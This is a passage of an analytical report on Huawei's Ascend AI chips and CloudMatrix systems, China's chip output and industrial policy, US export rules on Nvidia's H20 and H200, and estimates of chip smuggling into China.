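Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, tested the system with DeepSeek-R1. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them. The engineers spread each layer's experts, with some duplicates, over 320 dies (160 chips), one to a die. Each die then fetches very little from memory at each step, but every token's data has to cross the network to its eight experts and back in each of these layers.

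In decode, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second while keeping every user's wait below 50 milliseconds a token. DeepSeek has reported an average of 1,850 for each of its Nvidia H800s. When the engineers cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, the 910C's output fell to 538 tokens a second. In prefill, the 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second, compared with 4,026 for the H800, a figure that excludes repeated text the system had already processed.

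This is good evidence that a well-built network can let the 910C match a chip that is faster on paper. But Huawei's engineers tuned their software for one model and tested it on inputs of about 4,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's averages come from live traffic, which includes quiet hours and difficult requests. Nvidia had also deliberately weakened the rival chip's networking, and networking is where CloudMatrix is strong.

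A full CloudMatrix can do 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, but it uses more than five times as many chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips can do more than twice as much as CloudMatrix.

By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, up from just over 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). 董 attributes the 1,000 figure to the 950, but Xu and two other reports of the conference give it for the 910C. If each system has all 384 chips, they contain about 384,000 910Cs, well under the 610,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

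### Joining thousands

In 2025 Xu announced a much larger machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which would join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's coming Rubin system and 6.7 times the computing power. The first figure counts each of the two dies in a Rubin package as a processor. Nvidia now counts packages, and its system has 72, so Huawei would need about 114 times as many chips to deliver 6.7 times the computing power.

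Most existing systems are smaller. 董 reports that the machine Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. At a conference in September, Huawei said that systems built from the 950 had entered commercial use, but did not give their size. It also presented a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s there. Huawei may be offering this system in addition to the 15,488-chip one in the 2025 plan, not instead of it, since Jin (2026) reports in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* that Huawei presented the larger system again.

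A network of 8,192 chips can't give every pair full speed at a reasonable cost. Engineers test a network by imagining it cut in half, with every chip on one side sending data to a chip on the other. In a non-blocking network, the links across the cut must carry everything those chips can send:

- CloudMatrix 384: 192 chips × 0.4 TB/s ≈ 77 TB/s
- Atlas 950 SuperPoD: 4,096 chips × 1 TB/s ≈ 4,100 TB/s

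The second figure is 53 times the first, and the data would also have to pass through more tiers of switches. CloudMatrix already has 448 switch chips for its 384 Ascend chips.

Huawei instead arranged its network as a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, a rack connects 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip travels through links that many chips share. Huawei advertises 16 petabytes per second for the whole machine, which is the 2 terabytes per second that each chip can send and receive combined, multiplied by 8,192 chips. This total measures how fast data can enter and leave the network, but Huawei has not published how fast data can move between the two halves of the machine.

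The missing number matters most for jobs that send much of their data between pods. Suppose the links out of each pod could carry a quarter of the data its chips can send. If every chip sent data to other chips at random, seven-eighths of the traffic would leave its pod, and the chips could send at only 0.25 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 29 percent of their rated speed. A job that kept 90 percent of its traffic inside the pod would not slow down, because the links could carry the other 10 percent.

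Jobs suffer least when engineers can divide them so that the heavy traffic stays local. Answering many separate users is the easiest to divide, since each rack or pod can run its own copy of the model. For training, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism also work well because they send fairly little data over long distances. In data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of the model on different data and combine the resulting updates after each step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits single calculations across chips, which requires constant exchange between them, so it should stay within a rack.

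Mixture-of-experts models fall in between. They send many very small messages, so how fast a chip can send and receive them matters more than the capacity of each link. Epoch AI considers these models a good match for the SuperPoD if Huawei's software can keep most of the traffic local. A very large machine can then spread a model's experts over more chips, so each weak chip has less to do.

Huawei's evidence that larger systems improve training is a simulation. 杨 reports that, in a simulated cluster of 100,000 chips, the chips used 2.75 times as much of their peak computing power when the cluster was built from 4,000-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers. Huawei also said that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time with ordinary servers. If it took 40 percent, eliminating it would speed up training by a factor of only 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6). Communication would have to take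 at least 64 percent of the time to explain a factor of 2.75, unless the larger systems also save time in some other way. Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, since Nvidia's current systems connect 72 chips.

Huawei makes a stronger case for its network protocol, UnifiedBus. Nvidia uses one protocol within a rack and another between racks. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm and a co-author of the CloudMatrix paper, told 凤凰网 that converting between two protocols takes at least a microsecond, while passing data from one part of a UnifiedBus network to another takes about 150 nanoseconds. But a common protocol doesn't shorten the distance between chips or add bandwidth to the links they share. CloudMatrix also still has separate networks for traffic between systems and for the rest of the data centre.

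### Power, light and reliability

Large systems also need more power, much of it for moving data. Copper wires carry data using little power, but at these speeds they can link two neighbouring racks at most. Nvidia keeps its group of 72 chips in one rack so it can use copper. Huawei's systems fill many racks and need optical links, with modules at each end that convert electrical signals to light and back.

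According to Huawei figures reported by TechNode, the 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system uses 5,500 units of a new optical device, Hi-ONE, in place of 40,000 conventional optical modules, saving more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, or roughly a fifth of the up to 700 watts that an H100 draws. 董 puts the number of modules replaced at 48,000, which is more consistent with the devices' capacity, because 5,500 devices at 7.2 terabits per second carry as much as 49,500 modules at 0.8.

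Hi-ONE sits about five centimetres from the chip, which saves power by shortening the electrical signal's path. Putting the optics inside the chip's package would shorten the path further, to about five millimetres. Xu told 凤凰网 that Huawei's approach costs almost 40 percent less and that a failed optical part doesn't ruin an AI chip. Avoiding the loss of AI chips matters more to Huawei than to a company with plenty of them.

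Larger systems are also harder to keep running because they have more parts that can fail. If each optical module had one chance in a thousand of failing on a given day, a system with 48,000 would lose 48 a day on average. Xu said Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable and that its systems detect faults and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei expects the 960 system to be available 99.8 percent of the time, which allows about 18 hours of downtime a year.

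Power also limits how many chips can work at one site. 凤凰网 reports that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao said that about 200,000 chips is a fairly conservative size given the electricity supply of a single data-centre campus in China, and that such clusters are for training models with trillions of parameters. If Huawei's cluster uses 950DTs, it would need about four-fifths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

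### CANN and CUDA

Programmers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN translates it into instructions for the chip. Zuo and colleagues write that CANN has the same structure as CUDA, with a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages memory and running programs, and libraries of ready-made operations. An adapter lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips.

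They also write that developers can get close to peak performance with minimal changes to their code. Developers outside Huawei have had a worse experience. Epoch AI calls CANN far less mature than CUDA and difficult to work with, and DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Both accounts can be true because Huawei's engineers can make a known model run very well, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, while an outside laboratory trying something new runs into missing operations and undiscovered bugs.

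Some of the difficulty of programming Ascends came from the chips themselves. Earlier Ascends apply each instruction to a whole block of data at once, which saves silicon but makes irregular work awkward. CUDA programs instead describe many small threads that handle their own data and can take different paths. The 950 supports both styles and can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps when the data is scattered. Huawei used some scarce logic area for these features, presumably because it regards programming as one of its main handicaps.

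Huawei has also opened its software to outsiders. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025 and to document how other programs can work with its compiler. In early 2026 Huawei (2026) announced that CANN was fully open source and supported popular outside tools, including Triton, a language for writing fast AI programs, and vLLM, which serves models to users. Huawei can afford to give CANN away because it makes its money on hardware.

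The chip shortage might now speed up CANN's development. CUDA improved partly because the leading AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and reported what went wrong. Export controls push Chinese laboratories to use Ascend, and the shortage gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. Their complaints and fixes improve CANN, which attracts more users. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their models, so Huawei can study the designs that its chips have to run.

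Liao gave 凤凰网 a different reason for optimism: leading laboratories now write large, specialised programs in newer languages because they can no longer get good performance from PyTorch and CUDA's standard libraries alone. Compilers for those languages can target several kinds of chip, so a laboratory's past investment in CUDA matters less. Liao thinks Huawei's software is now approaching parity with Nvidia's.

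Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a date, and Liao is hardly neutral. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. The new compilers also need a version for each chip, and developers usually work on Nvidia's first. A laboratory that can't get enough Ascends also has less reason to rewrite its programs for them. The best evidence would be a leading Chinese laboratory training its main model on Ascends while it could still buy Nvidia chips.

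### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. It estimates Huawei's total from the supply of each kind of memory and converts each chip to H100-equivalents. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's and counts each 910C as about 0.79 of an H100.

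| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All Ascends | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, mostly B300s and Rubins, come to 23 million H100e, or 3.9 each. Huawei's share is therefore

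880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about 15 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. At the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates, the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces is 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's computing power is also growing more slowly than its number of chips. By the same conversion, the Ascends it made from late 2024 to the end of 2025 averaged about 0.66 H100e each, and the average for 2026 is 0.59. If the chips made in 2025 had the same mix as those from the whole period, the number of chips rises by almost 90 percent in 2026 but computing power rises by only about two-thirds.

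The estimate depends on several uncertain inputs. The 750,000 figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans, and the amount of smuggled memory is inferred from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung products. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is probably too high, given CXMT's slow start. But no single input changes the result much. Without any Chinese HBM, Huawei's share would be 3.3 percent, and if the foreign stockpile had also run out before the year began, it would be 1.8 percent.

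The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. Multiplying each row of the table by the chip's bandwidth gives Huawei a total equal to about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply more than 20 million for Nvidia, so Huawei has between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei has 1.4 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth and about half a percent of its arithmetic. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode, and arithmetic is better for prefill and most training. Huawei would look worse in a 4-bit comparison, because the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

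All of these figures are peak rates. Good networking could let Huawei's systems achieve a larger share of their peak performance than a comparison of single chips suggests, but immature software reduces that share. To match Nvidia in 2026, Huawei's systems would have to achieve a share 26 times as large as Nvidia's. That is impossible if Nvidia's customers get even 4 percent of peak performance from their chips, because Huawei's systems would then need to exceed 100 percent of theirs.

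Xu told 凤凰网 that Huawei couldn't make enough Ascend chips to meet demand within China, so it had no plans for a general push abroad, though it was supplying small quantities to a few countries. Asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese laboratories to train on Ascend, he replied that the limit was how many chips it could produce. He expects supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and possibly later in China. He also said Huawei's data showed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, but Nvidia's sales there are restricted and, as he acknowledged, hard to measure.

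### Stacking logic dies

SMIC's limited transistor density leaves Huawei with few ways to make each chip faster. Huawei can put more or larger dies in each package, and it will have to do so to reach the fourfold gain it has promised between the 950 and the 970, because SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent. Its longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another so that a chip holds more transistors without taking up more space on the circuit board.

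The layers have to work as a single circuit, so they need far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack can provide. Factories therefore use hybrid bonding, which joins the layers copper to copper. Designers can then split a block of logic between the layers, so that a signal travels a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die on a long wire. Shorter wires need fewer amplifiers to keep signals strong, which saves space and power.

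Huawei is starting with phone processors. For its 2026 Kirin it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of chip, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher top speed. Epoch AI points out that the last two don't apply at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving with the clock lowered from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz and the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage:

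(2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.61

The lower settings would therefore save about 39 percent on any chip. If Huawei is right that performance stayed the same, stacking lets the new chip do as much work as the old one despite the lower settings.

AI chips are much harder to stack. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't choose the good dies first, so the yield of a two-layer stack is at best the square of the yield of one layer. With the defect density from the earlier example, 49 percent of stacks would work for a phone processor, 12 percent for a 400 mm² die and about 1 percent for an 800 mm² die. Heat is also harder to remove, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

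Stacking logic also makes it harder to keep the chip supplied with data. Memory connects along the edges of a logic die. Doubling the length and width of a die quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge, and stacking a second layer adds arithmetic without adding any edge. Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that the whole face of the die can carry data.

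These problems explain why Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until the 990, around 2030, after several generations of stacked Kirin phone chips. Phones sell in the tens of millions, so Huawei's factories can gain experience on small dies that run cool and still sell most of what they make. Export controls are a smaller obstacle to stacking than to lithography because they cover few bonding machines, but they do restrict tools for the vertical connections that a stack of three or more layers would need.

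Huawei's density targets suggest that it will eventually depend on those tools. It plans to increase the density of its phone chips from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, and then to 400 million in 2031. Two layers at the 155 million that Huawei gives for its 2025 chip would hold at most 310 million, so reaching 400 million requires a third layer or a much denser layout. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked design, Feynman, in 2028, the same year Huawei plans to release the unstacked Ascend 970. Two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class logic would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the Ascend 970's density.

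## State money and purchasing rules that favour domestic chips

The Chinese government invests in domestic chipmakers and pushes data centres to buy from them. In 2026 it blocked most of the Nvidia chips that the US had approved for export to China. Chinese designers now dominate their home market for high-end AI chips, but they can't supply enough to meet demand. Prices have risen, and the largest Chinese internet companies are still trying to buy whatever chips Nvidia can legally sell them.

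### Investment funds and plans

The best-known source of state money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of 687 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the 2024 round, to which six state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan.

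The fund buys shares in chipmakers and toolmakers. This suits companies that will lose money for years, because a patient shareholder can wait for a return while a bank expects interest from the first year. Hefei's city funds waited in this way with CXMT. The $100 billion is a poor measure of total state support because it excludes city government funding, tax breaks and low-interest loans, and it counts the full third round, which shareholders have pledged to pay in over several years. Much of the money also goes to ordinary chips and memory. Some may have been misused, since Chinese investigators opened corruption cases against several of the fund's managers in 2022.

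The government's plans have become less specific about targets. The State Council's 2014 guidelines for the chip industry, which launched the first fund, aimed for volume production at 16 and 14 nm by 2020 and for the main parts of the industry to reach the international frontier by 2030. SMIC met the first target, at least in small volumes, when it began making 14 nm chips in late 2019. *Made in China 2025*, the industrial plan of 2015, set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. The Communist Party Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, issued in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and five other fields, but gave no number for chips.

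### Cheap power and purchasing rules

Most Chinese AI companies would rather buy from Nvidia, and funding chip factories doesn't create customers for domestic chips. Officials have therefore tried to make those chips cheaper to run and foreign ones harder to use.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes how a 2022 national plan steers computing that can tolerate delays towards western regions, including these three, where renewable power is in surplus. That surplus meant the provinces could afford the discounts.

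A chip that needs 50 percent more electricity at half the price costs 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much to power, so the full discount more than offsets the inefficiency. But electricity is a small part of an AI chip's cost. Suppose a card draws one kilowatt around the clock, including its share of cooling and networking, and power costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The annual bill is 8,760 × 0.5 = 4,380 yuan, and halving it saves about 11,000 yuan over five years. An Ascend 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The discount is worth about 14 percent of the card's price, which would matter to a buyer choosing between two similar chips but probably not to one who strongly preferred Nvidia.

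Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, so the rule could affect a large share of the market. But its sources described guidance to companies, and without a published text it is hard to know how strictly officials apply it.

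Many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 already came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes officials spending months informally urging major private buyers to rely less on Nvidia.

### The H20 and the H200

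ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the number of H20s Chinese companies had bought before Washington began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025 at about 1.5 million. Washington relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from its Chinese H20 sales.

By then Beijing had turned against the chip. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told them to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, after selling almost $18 billion of them before the April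 rule.

Washington next offered China a much better chip. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same peak arithmetic rate, which is nearly seven times the H20's. A January 2026 rule opened the H200 to case-by-case review. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists the rule's conditions as assurances about American supply and security, third-party testing, and protection against remote use by prohibited parties.

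By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but no H200s had shipped. Tom's Hardware attributes the stalemate at customs to conflicting rules. US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so no buyer could obey both. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

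Beijing relaxed its position somewhat that summer. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for running models. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

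Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in smaller quantities. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason for stopping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

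These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. That revenue would pay for 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the value of an H100 in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI studied. Nvidia may not have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales by then, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the stock. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia has to answer to investors for it. The number of chips that reached the mainland is probably lower than both 600,000 and 96,000. If "several" companies means five, it is about 50,000, plus whatever the intermediaries brought in.

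That is far below what forecasters expected. In early 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s during the year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would provide about 60 percent of it and domestically made Ascends about 25 percent. Converted by 8-bit arithmetic rate, the H200 share comes to

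0.6 × 320,000 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 437,000 H200s

so 50,000 would be about a ninth of the forecast. The market research firm TrendForce had also thought that Chinese cloud companies would buy H200s aggressively if sales went well, according to I-Connect007. The demand was there, but a US licence doesn't give anyone permission to import a chip into China.

Grunewald's forecast may prove more accurate in total than in its breakdown. Its Ascend share equals about 180,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, domestic chips have more than made up for the missing H200s. Part of the difference probably comes from Huawei's 950PR. Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's output. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, which is easier for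 China to make.

### Chinese designers other than Huawei

Purchasing rules have also helped smaller designers. T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to the search company Baidu, so each has a large customer in its parent company. Cambricon, founded by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells to outside companies. Hygon also makes ordinary server processors, based on technology it licensed from the American company AMD.

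The table compares them with Huawei. The 2025 shipment figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported by Khaleej Times, and Hygon's figure is 5 percent of IDC's total for Chinese vendors. The other columns come from ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimates.

| Designer | Cards shipped in 2025 | Chips shipped to date | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 1,250,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 470,000 | 0.15 |
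| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 200,000 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 170,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 160,000 | 0.17 |

The four smaller companies have together shipped a million chips, but these equal only 167,000 H100e, compared with about 700,000 for Huawei. Their average chip has about as much arithmetic power as an H20, so counting cards overstates their importance. In *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators and expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025, with more than half from Huawei. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of the 1.65 million cards in IDC's count.

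Cambricon has the most ambitious plans. It aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware cites. Up to 300,000 of these were to be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Only about 20 percent of its largest dies worked, the yield that the defect density in the earlier example would give for a die of about 620 mm². Cambricon depends on the same SMIC production lines as Huawei, and it had not formally launched the 690 by September. Its revenue and profit more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), but that probably isn't fast enough to reach 500,000 unless the second half is much stronger.

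Other designers are growing quickly too. Moore Threads, which makes graphics chips, took in 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the same half-year, more than in all of 2025, and cut its losses by 96 percent, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its ByteDance shipments to 100,000 chips this year, and TrendForce reports that Iluvatar gave ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself.

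### What refusing foreign chips costs

When Beijing keeps foreign chips out, domestic makers get more orders and more users to find faults in their products, but Chinese AI companies have less computing power today.

Market figures make the policy look successful. Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024, and Bernstein analysts thought its share could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in spring 2026 that it had already dropped to zero. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market this year. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

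Market share is a bad measure of self-sufficiency when a government is blocking the competition. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the 4 million cards shipped in China in 2025. If China had imported no cards, their share would have been 100 percent, and the country would have had 59 percent fewer cards.

Prices are a better guide to whether domestic supply is adequate, and they suggest it isn't. The Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, an increase TrendForce puts at about 30 percent. The older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Quotes for the new 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. That is about $37,000, close to the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes for the much more powerful B300.

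Expensive grey-market HBM explains some of this. Strong demand is probably another reason, since 950PR prices had already risen about 20 percent in the spring, after DeepSeek released a model tuned for Ascend chips.

Buyers' behaviour suggests the same. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card weak enough to need no licence, at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of their orders. Buyers who expect rationing tend to inflate their orders, so real demand may be well below 3 million. Even so, Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문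 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026) points out that these companies had largely passed over a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because it cost too much for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has doubled.

Costs are also straining smaller buyers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Eighty percent said their infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because of AI projects.

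The chips in Hong Kong show roughly how much computing power China is turning down. If there are 600,000, they come to about two-thirds of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese designers had shipped by April 2026. Even 200,000, the most that Beijing reportedly considered letting in, would exceed the combined shipments to date of the four smaller designers in the table.

What Chinese chipmakers gain in return is less clear. Huawei already sells every Ascend it can make, so another 600,000 H200s would hardly have reduced its sales in 2026. The usual argument for protecting a young industry, that its factories would otherwise stand idle, is therefore weak here. The H200s would have lowered Huawei's prices, leaving it less profit to spend on research. They would also have let Chinese engineers keep working with Nvidia's software. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its spring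 model and didn't offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Laboratories with plenty of H200s would have less reason to work with Huawei in this way, and Huawei badly needs that work to improve its software.

Beijing's strongest reason for caution may be that it can't rely on Washington. In less than two years, the United States blocked the H20, allowed it again and then allowed sales of the much better H200, before Nvidia stopped shipping that chip as well. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory that will take years to fill needs some assurance that Nvidia won't return to the market just as the factory opens. Huang makes a related argument against US controls, that they help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing itself kept the H200 out for most of 2026.

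The compromise that officials reportedly offered in July, with some H200s for training and Chinese chips for running models, is therefore sensible given its aims. It lets in foreign chips where domestic ones are weakest and reserves the work that Chinese designers can already handle for them. DeepSeek reportedly plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

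The harm to China from keeping foreign chips out will probably grow before it shrinks. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed in an analysis that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above most estimates. It still found that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. The think tank uses this to argue for keeping US controls, but Chinese executives also expect shortages. Ma reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that will last until at least the middle of 2028. Zhao said computing chips may stay scarce after that.

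## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies have covered part of their shortage with chips that the United States tried to keep from them. Smugglers have brought some of these chips into China, in violation of US law. Chinese companies use others over the internet in data centres abroad, which US rules mostly allowed until November 2026. The central estimates are about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and about a million available to Chinese renters in spring 2026. Either figure could be off by a factor of two.

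Washington keeps some influence over how operators abroad use the chips they rent out, because the chips stay in buildings that a friendly government can inspect and the operators usually want to buy more later. It permanently loses control over smuggled chips, although their owners can't count on Nvidia for repairs.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so the researchers counted chips at both points and combined the results.

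One supply-side estimate of smuggled chips is about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It adds up the allegations in indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine other cases | about 27,000 | Court papers and journalism |

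Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of the total, and the allegations behind both were unproven at the time of the count.

This raw total needs two corrections that pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or overstated, and some chips never reached China. But many schemes never come to light at all. Roughly,

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

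If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others went to China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Reducing that by a fifth to allow for bad reporting leaves 152,000. The estimate of total smuggling then depends on the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

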